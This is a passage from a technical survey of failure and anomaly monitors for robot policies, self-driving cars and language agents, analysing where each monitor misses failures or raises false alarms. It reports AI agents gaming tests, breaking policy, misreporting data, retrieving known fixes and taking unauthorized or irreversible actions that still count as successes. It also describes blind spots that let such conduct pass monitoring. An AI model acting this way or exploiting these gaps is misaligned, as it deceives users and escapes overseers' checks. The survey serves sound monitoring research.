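All three monitors scored much lower on unseen tasks, so the objection is partly right. But the two trained networks stayed above 20% even on new skills, so some warning signs carried over. Mahalanobis distance did best on the training skills but fell below 20% on new ones. It measured how much closer a step was to failed steps than to successful ones, so it doesn't represent a success-only reference here either. On a real robot with one of eight tasks held out, the new monitor scored 25.8% and SAFE's LSTM version scored 25.1%, so the advantage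 of training on earlier steps nearly disappeared.

The failures in a held-out skill may still be of a type that appears in the training data, since a robot can miss its grasp both when stacking and when opening a drawer. A stricter test would remove every failed grasp from training and then measure how many failed grasps the monitor caught.

A small experiment in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* shows that a monitor can catch one kind of failure and miss another. The monitor splits the policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and uses those with a recognizable meaning, such as "the gripper is about to close". The experiment included the stove task, with 11 failures, and a task in which a real robot stacked two cups inside a third, with 14 failures. Each task had only 8 successes. In the cup task, the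 monitor caught all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first.

The researchers trained the monitor on all attempts except the one being scored, so it had three other first-cup failures to learn from when scoring each one, but it still missed them. According to the paper, these attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned. The researchers compared the monitor only with one trained with the same labels on the full, unsplit activity. They did not include a novelty baseline, which might have caught these failures.

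The small number of failures only partly explains the monitor's weaker results on the real robot. With the simulated data cut to the same number of episodes, the typical AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the same kind of monitor on the two real tasks. In simulation, failed episodes ran to the time limit, and about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure. Stopping early protects the robot, but it gives a classifier little of the failure to learn from.

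### Separating known failures from anomalies

A monitor can keep a separate category for episodes that resemble neither recorded successes nor recorded failures. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a four-legged robot that photographs gauges at industrial sites. The monitor has one network trained on 14 videos of successful inspections and another trained on 14 videos of known failures, such as a gauge that was hidden or viewed from too wide an angle. Each network predicts the next camera image in compressed form, and a large prediction error means the video is unlike that network's training data.

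The monitor then uses both errors to classify the video. It classifies the video as a known failure if only the success network's error is high, a success if only the failure network's error is high, and an anomaly if both are high. The test anomalies were videos with glare, shadows or blur, which neither network had trained on. An ordinary two-way classifier could only have labeled them as successes or known failures.

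The monitor correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies when each threshold was the 90th percentile of its calibration scores. At the 95th percentile, it correctly classified only 34 successes and 41 anomalies, so the results depended heavily on the threshold.

The success network is a true success-only reference, and by itself it flagged 50 of the 53 anomalies, including every one that the failure network caught. A known failure was sorted correctly only if it exceeded the success network's threshold, and a success only if it stayed below it. That network alone must therefore have flagged at least 34 of the 37 known failures and passed at least 41 of the 45 successes. Adding labeled failures helped the robot choose what to do next, but did not help the monitor detect that something was wrong. The robot came back later to gauges with a known failure,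 and zoomed in when an anomaly came from a distant, blurry view.

This test favored a reference built only from successful episodes. Successful videos all showed a centered, readable gauge, and Ho and colleagues defined anomalies as conditions in which the robot could not get a reading. The test included no harmless novelty that could set off false alarms, whereas a robot that takes on new tasks encounters harmless novelty constantly.

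## Monitoring self-driving cars against ordinary driving: SelfOracle and its successors

A self-driving car drives until someone stops it, so an episode has no finished task, such as a folded towel, to judge it by. Engineers therefore often build the car's monitor from ordinary driving, whether or not anyone has labeled the outcomes. One line of such monitors began with SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). It monitors policies that keep a car in its lane by turning camera images into steering angles.

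### From camera image to alarm

SelfOracle sees only the images from the car's front camera. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Training on ordinary driving makes the network good at rebuilding ordinary scenes, and it should do worse on unfamiliar ones. The score is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

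error = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel and all C color channels of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. The monitor averages this error over the last few images so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm, then compares the average with a threshold.

To set the threshold, an engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. SelfOracle then fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the errors on ordinary images:

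f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

Here α controls the curve's shape, β controls its scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability equal 1. In one example, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error was 15/392, or 0.038. Under this fit, 5% of errors are above 0.056 and 1% are above 0.065, so these are the thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%.

Conformal prediction needs at least 19 episodes for a 5% target and far more for a stricter one. A fitted curve can give a threshold for a rate of 1 in 10,000 even if no recorded error was that high, but the threshold is then only as accurate as the curve's tail. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so 100,000 of them provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent images would.

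### "Nominal" means sunny

Stocco and colleagues recorded their reference data, which they call "nominal", by driving in the Udacity simulator, a program for training and testing driving policies. They drove ten laps on each of three closed tracks, covering both directions, in the default sunny weather, with no other traffic and at no more than 30 miles per hour. They trained the policies on the resulting 124,638 images and the autoencoder on the same laps.

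The paper describes no step that removed crashes or lane departures from these laps. Stocco and colleagues wanted policies that could drive several sunny laps without either, but this requirement applied to the policies, not the reference data. They also note that the choice of normal conditions was arbitrary. They could have treated rain at night as normal and snow as abnormal, as long as the training data left out the abnormal condition.

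The reference therefore includes all episodes from sunny laps, regardless of outcome. It is probably still close to a success-only reference, because people who drive slowly around an empty track to demonstrate lane-keeping seldom crash.

That would change if engineers built the reference from a policy's own sunny laps. If the policy often ran off the road at the same bend, the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct the approach to that failure well. The approach would then look normal, like the frequent stalls in the invented log of 1,000 episodes.

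### Catches and false alarms

For the test, three policies drove two laps on each track in each of eight conditions: the familiar sunshine, rain, fog, snow, a cycle of day and night, and that cycle combined with rain, with fog, and with snow. The weather grew stronger and weaker over a minute. Whenever the car hit an object or left the road, the simulator recorded a misbehavior and put the car back on the track.

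Stocco and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of 30 images, or about three seconds. They counted a misbehavior as caught only if the alarm came in the window that ended 50 images, or more than four seconds, before it. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels over 50 meters in that time. This test of prediction is stricter than the ones used for most of the robot-arm monitors. The table shows the results for a variational autoencoder, the version that caught the most misbehaviors at the 5% target.

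| | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviors caught | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False alarms in sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The 2019 preprint reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in ordinary conditions alongside the 77%, but its results table gives 4.6%, as does the final paper. Detection also depended on the choice of autoencoder. A version that predicted each image from earlier ones had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but it caught only 10% of misbehaviors at the 5% target because its scores rarely reached the threshold.

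The false-alarm figures for changed conditions depend on a counting rule. When several uneventful windows in a row set off alarms, Stocco and colleagues counted only the first, because that alarm would already have started a recovery procedure. This is reasonable for counting interruptions, but it doesn't show how long the monitor stayed in alarm. One version of SelfOracle raised no false alarms at the 1% target, and its results cover 16,242 uneventful windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the 5% target cover only 8,649. The missing 7,593 were presumably repeated alarms, and if so, the monitor was in alarm during about 53% of uneventful windows, which makes its detection of 77% of misbehaviors much less impressive.

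Some of these false alarms may have been correct but early. An alarm ten seconds before a crash counts as false because it comes before the window in which an alarm counts as detecting the crash.

SelfOracle's accuracy barely fell when Stocco and colleagues required it to raise alarms up to six seconds before a misbehavior. They found this surprising and attributed it to the weather, which was already unusual long before most misbehaviors. Signs of a particular crash should get clearer as the crash approaches, so such a small drop in accuracy suggests that SelfOracle was mostly detecting the weather.

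### Harmless fog and a crash in the sun

Suppose light fog raises the average error from 0.038 to 0.060 while the policy keeps the car in its lane. With the 5% threshold of 0.056, the monitor raises a false alarm. With the 1% threshold of 0.065, it raises no alarm, but it would also miss a crash caused by fog of the same density. Stocco and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms in changed conditions to weather like this, which differed from the training laps but was too mild to cause trouble.

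If the policy steers too little on a bend in sunny weather, the images on the approach look like those from the training laps, so the error stays near 0.038. The view becomes unusual only when the car reaches the edge of the road, which is too late to raise an alarm four seconds ahead.

The original test provided little evidence about such crashes, because the policies were meant to drive reliably in sunshine. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) included them in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* by using recordings of deliberately flawed policies, such as inadequately trained ones, driving in sunny weather. The table shows the share of failures that SelfOracle caught at different distances from the failure.

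| Time before failure | Extreme weather | Flawed policy in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 82% |
| 2 seconds | 96% | 49% |
| 3 seconds | 89% | 41% |

One would expect the steep drop seen in sunny conditions if the images became unfamiliar only as the car left its lane. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 meters in one second.

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) kept sunny driving as the reference but changed what happens after an alarm. Its autoencoder learned from 120,624 sunny images on the same three tracks. When the autoencoder's error passes 0.05, the system can slow the car, apply the emergency brake or safely switch off autonomous driving. DeepGuard predicted 80 to 93% of misbehaviors, depending on the policy, and its interventions prevented 89% of those it predicted. However, automatic intervention makes harmless novelty a bigger problem, because each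 false alarm can brake a car that was driving well.

### Retraining on scenes the car handled

A year after SelfOracle, Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) added driving outcomes to the definition of normal behavior. Their system compares each alarm with how well the car is driving at that moment. If the autoencoder's error is high but the car is close to the center of the road (within 1.5 meters on two tracks and 0.5 meters on the third), the alarm was probably false, and the system uses the image to help retrain the monitor. If the car is also driving badly, the system stores the image separately.

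A second version replaces the car's position with the policy's uncertainty, estimated by Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the policy many times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measures how much the steering angle varies. This version doesn't need to measure the car's position, but it indicates the outcome less directly, because a policy can consistently choose the wrong steering angle.

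Retraining reduced false alarms in sunshine. With the largest autoencoder, the average number of falsely flagged images per track fell from 149 to 3 when the car's position guided the retraining, and to 11 when uncertainty did. In rain, both versions raised the share of failures caught three seconds ahead from 73% to 91%.

Stocco and Tonella took the images for retraining from sunny laps and counted false alarms on other sunny laps, so these results don't show that the monitor learned to tolerate harmless weather. The false alarms they removed came from ordinary scenes that were rare in the original training data. Their system could also add rainy scenes that the car handled well to the training data, which would address harmless novelty directly, but they didn't test this.

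Adding rainy scenes could teach the monitor to accept some of the images that should warn of a crash. A car can be in the center of the road two seconds before it runs off a bend, so an image can pass the position check and still belong to a failure. It would be safer to wait several seconds and add the image only if the car had stayed on the road. Stocco and Tonella raise a related concern, that a monitor may become less sensitive if it learns from abnormal scenes in which the policy happened to drive acceptably, though they saw no sign of this in their tests.

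### Scoring the policy instead of the scene

A crash in sunny weather is hard to predict from images alone because the driving policy is at fault. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore scored attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel of the camera image affects the steering angle. On a normal stretch, the important pixels cluster along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before one failure, many of them were in the background.

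ThirdEye computes a map of how much the steering angle changes when each pixel changes slightly, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. It reduces the map to one number, which can be the map's average intensity, its change since the previous image, or an autoencoder's error in rebuilding it. The threshold again comes from a curve fitted to sunny driving. The reference laps are the same kind as before, but the monitor now checks how the policy responds to a scene rather than the scene itself.

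Grewal and colleagues also kept sunny driving as the reference. Their best method was a deep ensemble, a set of policies trained on the same data from different random starting points. The score is the variance of the policies' steering angles, which should be low on familiar scenes and higher on unfamiliar ones. The next table shows results averaged over one, two and three seconds before a failure. In each cell, the first number is the share of failures caught and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

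| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Flawed policy in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |

ThirdEye caught nearly all the failures in sunshine, where SelfOracle missed 43%, so scoring the policy's response helps in familiar scenes. But in every setting, most of ThirdEye's alarms were false. This may be partly because its threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues used the test results to choose the best of these rates for each monitor, so an engineer who had to choose beforehand would probably get somewhat worse results.

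It is also unclear how well the ensembles tolerate harmless weather. The paper says in one place that it counted false alarms on sunny laps, and in another that it measured the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions. If the first description is right, a figure of 100% means only that the ensemble raised no false alarms in sunshine. It could still raise them in rain that the car handles well.

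The ensemble's success with flawed policies may not extend to ensembles that share the flaw. Grewal and colleagues trained new policies for the ensembles and apparently ran them on existing recordings of other policies' laps. If so, when a flawed policy left the road, the score measured how much healthy policies disagreed about how to steer, given its camera images. That could work well as a monitor, since a car can carry a separate ensemble. But if the ensemble's members had all trained on the same inadequate data, for instance, they might agree on the wrong steering angle.

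### Using outcomes in newer driving systems

More recent work uses failures directly, though not always for monitoring. *RefineDrive* (2026) improves a vision-language-action model for driving by training it on examples of its own mistakes. To find them, it replays the model's planned paths in a simulator and selects every path that leads to an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area. The same labels could provide a reference like SAFE's, in which a drive counts as a success or failure based on its outcome, whatever the weather.

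*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that is closer to a monitor. The system predicts a quantity called "fear" and hands control to an expert or a backup policy when fear passes an adaptive threshold. The driving policy then learns from what the expert or backup did. Neither paper settles whether driving monitors in general have moved away from ordinary driving as their reference. All the monitors that Grewal and colleagues compared in 2024 still used ordinary driving to set their thresholds.

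### From the simulator to the road

Researchers test these monitors in simulators partly because public recordings of real driving are seldom useful for this. Stocco and colleagues couldn't use Udacity's real driving data because it contained no crashes or lane departures. They cite a study in which simulated images produced steering errors similar to those from real images. This supports testing driving policies in a simulator, but a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on how much ordinary scenes vary. Three empty tracks in constant sunshine vary far less than real streets, where a monitor would also encounter roadworks, low sun, dirty lenses and other vehicles.

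Even the simulated false-alarm rates would be too high for daily use. An hour of driving contains about 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. At 0.2%, there would be two or three. In the test, about 3% of the windows in changed conditions came shortly before a misbehavior. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, so a much larger share of alarms would be false.

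Grewal and colleagues leave physical tests to future work and expect city driving to require changes to the methods. Tests of the 2026 system that predicts "fear" went somewhat further, using scenarios from logs of Waymo's self-driving cars and real mobile robots. But a log records only what happened with the original driver in control, so it can't directly show whether another policy would have crashed without a takeover.

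A real fleet would also need a different definition of "nominal". Cars that drive all year encounter rain and darkness, so a monitor with a reference limited to sunny days would raise alarms for much of the winter. Adding rainy drives would reduce those alarms, but unless someone removed the drives that ended badly, the monitor would also learn to treat the conditions before a crash in the rain as normal.

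## A language-agent monitor fitted to successful runs: One-class Agent Tracing

For a language agent, an episode is a written record, usually called a run or a trace, that begins with a request. At each step the language model writes some text and usually calls a tool, such as a web search or a database query, and the tool's output becomes part of what the model reads next. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 such traces by hand. In one task, the agent had to copy two particular lines of a long text file into a new file. It could use a file-reading tool or write a Python program. The benchmark graded only outcomes, so the run succeeded with either method if the new file was correct.

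A failed run can go wrong long before it ends. In one example, an agent had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and the electric-car charging stations near it. At step 6 it looked for the hospital on Wikipedia and found nothing. At step 7 it named the wrong hospital from memory. It then reasonably searched for charging stations near that hospital, and gave a wrong answer at step 9. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to find steps like step 7 automatically. Their method, One-class Agent Tracing, is fitted only to successful runs and needs no labels on individual steps.

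### From a step to a score

The method first turns each step t into a vector of 64 numbers, h_t. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, processes the run, and the method averages the last layer's outputs over all the words in a step, then compresses the average to get h_t. Using only the last word of each step worked much worse, probably because errors often occur in the middle of a step, in the reasoning or in what the agent sends to a tool.

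The vectors of a run trace a path that starts from the request. The method divides each step number by the total number of steps, so that every run lasts from time 0 to time 1, and draws a smooth curve X through the vectors. A small network follows this curve with an internal state z, which it updates over each short stretch of time:

new z = old z + f(z) × (change in X)

Here f is the part the network learns. It determines how a movement of the curve changes the state. With ever shorter stretches, this rule becomes what mathematicians call a controlled differential equation. From the state at step t, the network computes ĥ_t, the vector it expects there, and the score is the squared distance between the two:

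score = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²

Training makes these distances small on successful runs, so a step that fits the usual movement of such runs should get a low score.

A simpler version computes the whole expected path from the request alone. It did worse, plausibly because it allows only one path per request, while an agent can often complete a task in several ways. Feeding in the actual steps solves this, but the curve then passes through the step that the method is scoring. The expected vector is therefore a reconstruction, like SelfOracle's rebuilt camera image, rather than a forecast.

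Yeh and colleagues flag either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above the 80th percentile of steps in held-out successful runs. In the hospital run, step 7 scored very high and the final answer scored moderately high.

### How well it finds the errors

Yeh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B attempt 203 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A run succeeded if its answer satisfied every item on the task's checklist. The same model graded the answers, and the researchers checked all of its judgments. In total, 103 runs succeeded and 100 failed. The researchers dropped 12 failures that the agent hadn't caused, such as those where a search service kept timing out, and marked the steps that contributed to the other 88. Failed runs averaged about seven steps, of which one or two were errors.

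AUROC here is the chance that an error step scores higher than a sound step *from the same failed run*, which differs from its meaning for the robot monitors. The table also includes a second benchmark, Who&When, and two classical methods that learn from successful steps but ignore their order.

| Method | AUROC, MCP-Atlas | AUROC, Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| One-class Agent Tracing | 0.629 | 0.758 |
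| Isolation forest | 0.589 | not tested |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.569 | not tested |
| GPT-5, asked to name the errors | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o, asked to name the errors | 0.509 | 0.566 |
| One step chosen at random | 0.529 | 0.547 |

One-class Agent Tracing separates errors from sound steps only modestly on MCP-Atlas. In a run with one error and six sound steps, it would rank the error above 3.8 of the sound steps on average, compared with three for guessing. Its lead over the isolation forest is 0.04, which could be luck, since random choice scored 0.529 when it should average 0.5. When One-class Agent Tracing flagged three steps per run, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, was 0.420, against 0.411 for both classical methods. Modeling how a run moves from step to step therefore added little on the kind of task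 the monitor was trained on.

The lead over the language models is larger, but the comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage. They named a few suspect steps instead of scoring every step, so most steps tied. Newer models would probably do better. But One-class Agent Tracing takes only about a second per run, including the time to compute the vectors, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents. These runs are longer, at 20 steps on average, and only the earliest decisive error counts as an error, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Because GPT-4o also writes differently from Qwen, Yeh and colleagues adjusted the new vectors to match the spread and correlations of those from MCP-Atlas. They used no labels, but they estimated the adjustment from the same runs they tested on. When they estimated it from four-fifths of the runs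 and tested on the rest, every measure fell, and they describe that result only as competitive with GPT-5. The 0.758 thus depends on having the whole batch of runs, so it is more relevant to studying old failures than to monitoring a new run.

Some errors look like ordinary steps. In one run, the agent wrongly concluded at step 1 that it had no suitable tool for reading a crime record. The step got a low score, perhaps because, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, agents in successful runs make similar remarks before finding another way. The score became very high only at step 11, when the agent reported that it couldn't access the file.

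### Locating an error and predicting a failure

One-class Agent Tracing tries to locate the error in a run that has already failed. The operator of a live agent has a different problem, because the run isn't over and may well succeed. Yeh and colleagues describe locating the error as "strictly harder" than telling failed runs from successful ones, but a method that does well at either task can still be useless for the other.

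Both sets of test runs contained only failures, so an AUROC of 0.63 or 0.76 is no evidence about whether failed runs score higher than successful ones. Suppose the three steps of a failed run score 2, 3 and 9, and the error is at the third. The method has located the error perfectly, but if the steps of a successful run score 10, 11 and 12, a monitor that compared the two runs would pick the successful one as the failure. If instead every step of the failed run scores 20 and every step of the successful run scores 5, the scores identify the failed run but don't show where the error is.

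On Who&When, the earliest flagged step came before or at the decisive error in 68% of runs, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that the method often finds where a failure starts. But the flagged steps included the decisive error in only 33% of runs, so in at least a third of runs the first flag came before the decisive error. Such a flag might be an early warning, or it might be the kind of false alarm that occurs just as often in successful runs. Only a test that includes successful runs can separate the two.

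The threshold would also need to change. By design, about 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If the seven steps of a typical run crossed it independently, 79% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. Even a threshold exceeded by only 5% of steps would set off an alarm in 30% of successful runs. High scores probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower both figures, but alarm rates close to these would still be too high for practical use. An engineer could instead calibrate on the peak score of each successful run, as the robot monitors do. Yeh and colleagues held out about 21 successful runs, so for a 5% target the threshold would be the highest of the 21 peaks. It is unknown how many failed runs would still cross it.

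A live monitor couldn't compute the current score. At step 5, nobody knows whether the run will last 7 steps or 20, so the monitor can't divide by the total. The shape of the smooth curve around step 5 also depends on later steps. An engineer would have to measure time differently, for example as a share of the maximum number of steps, compute the curve from past steps only, and retrain the network. The engineer would then have to test the monitor on new successful and failed runs, counting the failures it detected before the agent did something it couldn't undo, at a fixed rate of false alarms on successful runs.

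### What a successful run can hide

The quality of a success-only reference depends on the check used to decide which runs count as successes. MCP-Atlas checks the final answer. Many other agent benchmarks also check only the result, so a run in which the agent broke a rule along the way can still enter the reference as an example of normal behavior.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark scores the end of the run, for instance by comparing the database with the expected result. Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 read the whole conversation and check six things:

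- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had really done what it told the customer it had done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

They call a run that achieves the task but fails any of these checks a "corrupt success". Three agents attempted each task four times.

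| Agent | Shop: success rate | Shop: corrupt share of successes | Airline: success rate | Airline: corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the GPT-5 judge on about 94 to 95% of them. For this check, they read only runs the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Among the agents, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy didn't allow, while Mistral-Large-3 most often got data wrong, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating a refund.

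Suppose an engineer fits a monitor to Mistral-Large-3's successful runs in the shop. Three-quarters of those runs contain a violation. If many of the violations are of the same kind, that conduct is common in the reference, so its p_s is high and its novelty score is low. Adding failures with outcome labels wouldn't solve this, because a corrupt success is still labeled "success".

The seriousness of the problem depends on which rules matter. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examined runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score. In one of these runs, a customer had booked overlapping flights by mistake, and the agent canceled the right two. But it broke one rule by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and another, against subjective comments, by remarking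 that her itinerary now made more sense. Writing and calling a tool at once made up 449 of the 723 violations recorded across all of Claude's runs. An operator might be happy for a monitor to treat that as normal, but o4-mini skipped a customer's identity check seven times, and an operator would probably want a monitor to flag that.

Studies that count only forbidden actions find fewer corrupt successes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorized change. On the 156 tasks with unambiguous instructions, the figure was 4.1%. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 1 of 152 successful airline runs broke a rule in one set and 10 of 189 in another. According to the paper, this is because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails anyway. On AgentDojo,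 a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. The figures from Cao and colleagues are much higher partly because they also cover what the agent told the customer, and a false statement doesn't change the database.

Agents can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, the code editor company, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A monitor fitted to the original successes would treat looking up the fix as normal. That may be good practice for an agent working in a company, but a new bug has no known fix to look up. The reference data would also contain fewer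 examples of the agent solving problems by itself.

A stricter check can keep cheating out of the reference. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of software tasks that take hours, agents submitted work designed to get around the tests in 132 of 1,300 runs. The benchmark's defenses rejected all 132, so none counted as a success. *SWE-Marathon* acknowledges that cheating could still have passed if it left no trace in the record.

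Harmful actions are harder to screen out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in agents' runs, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. A simple text search missed 77% of these actions, so finding them required reading each run in full. An engineer who picks successful runs for a reference by their final score doesn't read them this way, so the reference may include unsafe actions.

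Another approach is to make safe conduct part of the definition of success. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair faults in running business software. A run passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic and a separate safety check finds that the repair survives a restart, protected data is intact and the agent stayed within its permissions. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. Some of these runs could have been counted as successes if the only test had been whether the service recovered.

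### Benign runs as the reference

Security researchers often define normal behavior by the absence of an attack. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds its reference from benign runs, in which the user makes a valid request and the tools reply as expected. A run can count as benign even if the agent fails the task.

TraceAegis uses only the log of tool calls. It arranges the tools in levels by the order in which benign runs use them, and splits the runs into short recurring sequences. A language model then summarizes when each sequence is appropriate. In a simulated clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. The monitor flags a new run if it contains a sequence not found in any benign run, or a familiar sequence under the wrong conditions, such as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

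Liu and colleagues created 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic and the same numbers for a company's purchasing department. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar ones that didn't fit the request. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs, and 97% of its alarms were correct. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it caught 93%, but only 72% of its alarms were correct. In a test at a technology company, in-house attackers produced 140 runs with disturbed sequences, for example by making the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of them.

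The share of correct alarms would be much lower in practice. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, point out that attacks made up about half of TraceAegis's test runs. If they made up 2%, the same detection and false-alarm rates in the clinic would leave only about 37% of alarms correct. One of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would do worse, raising about 12 false alarms for each correct one at that attack rate. Changing only the proportion of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks moved the share of correct alarms between 4% and 12%.

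A benign reference and a success-only reference admit different runs:

| Run | In a success-only reference? | In a benign reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid request, but the agent fails at the task | No | Yes |
| An attacker misleads the agent, which still completes the user's task | Yes | No |
| Valid request, and the agent completes the task by breaking a rule | Yes | Yes |

The top row shows why a benign reference is a poor basis for predicting failure: honest mistakes that the agent makes often will look normal. This is an advantage for detecting attacks, since mere incompetence shouldn't set off a security alarm. The middle row is a danger for success-only monitors, because an agent that books the right flight but also sends the customer's details to a stranger still counts as successful.

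Neither definition excludes the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues counted, which occurred with ordinary customers and working tools. Removing them requires checking each whole run against the agent's rules, which can rule out most of the data. Only 16% of Mistral-Large-3's runs in the shop both achieved the task and passed all six checks, so collecting 100 such runs as a reference would take about 625 attempts.

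## A language-agent monitor built from all runs: automata from traces

Engineers don't have to check each run to build a reference from all episodes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built such references from logs of language agents that repair software, browse the web, operate desktop computers and serve customers. They summarize each log as an automaton, a map of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. Successful and failed runs go into the same map.

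### From a five-step run to an automaton

The method first replaces each step of a run with the name of its action, which removes the text of the messages. If a user reports a bug and the agent searches the code, edits a file, searches again and executes a test, the run becomes user, search, edit, search, execute. For a dataset of runs by SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported bugs, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 different commands into seven categories, such as search, edit and submit.

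The method then arranges all the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch for as long as their actions are the same. The example run has two search points in this tree, one after the user's message and one after the edit. The tree describes only runs already in the log, and it grows with almost every new run.

To shrink the tree, the method merges all points that share a last action. The two searches become a single state with one arrow to edit and another to execute, and the arrow from edit leads back to search. The automaton now has a loop, so it also accepts unrecorded runs, such as one where the agent searches and edits three times before the test. It has one state per action plus a starting state, or five states in the example. The automata for the twelve real datasets have between 7 and 43 states.

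Finally, the method counts how often each arrow occurs across all runs. It drops an arrow that occurs only once, unless its state has no other arrow. The counts give the probability of each next action. Suppose a log contains 1,000 searches, and the next action is an edit after 600 of them, a test after 390 and a submission after 10. The surprise of an action is −log₂ of its probability, so an edit has a surprise of about 0.7 bits and a submission about 6.6 bits. Cho and colleagues avoid probabilities of zero by adding one to every count, but this hardly changes the values in this example.

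### A run can fit perfectly and still fail

The simplest monitor replays a new run through the automaton and measures the share of steps that match its transitions. This score detects novelty very well. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset through another dataset's automaton, at most about half the steps matched, and the score separated these runs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 1.000. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, the automata also rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps.

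The same score had an AUROC of about 0.50 for separating failed runs from successful ones, no better than guessing. New SWE-agent runs fit their automaton almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.999, so the score varies too little to rank them well.

Frequent failures look normal here, like the stalls in the invented log of 1,000 episodes. If an agent often edits a file, runs a test and edits again without fixing the bug, the next run that does the same fits the automaton perfectly. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones, but each return followed a common transition.

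The automaton also tracks only the last action, so the thirtieth repetition of a loop fits it as well as the first. An automaton built only from successes would have the same weakness if successful runs contained the loop too. The failures in the reference data therefore can't fully explain the AUROC of 0.50.

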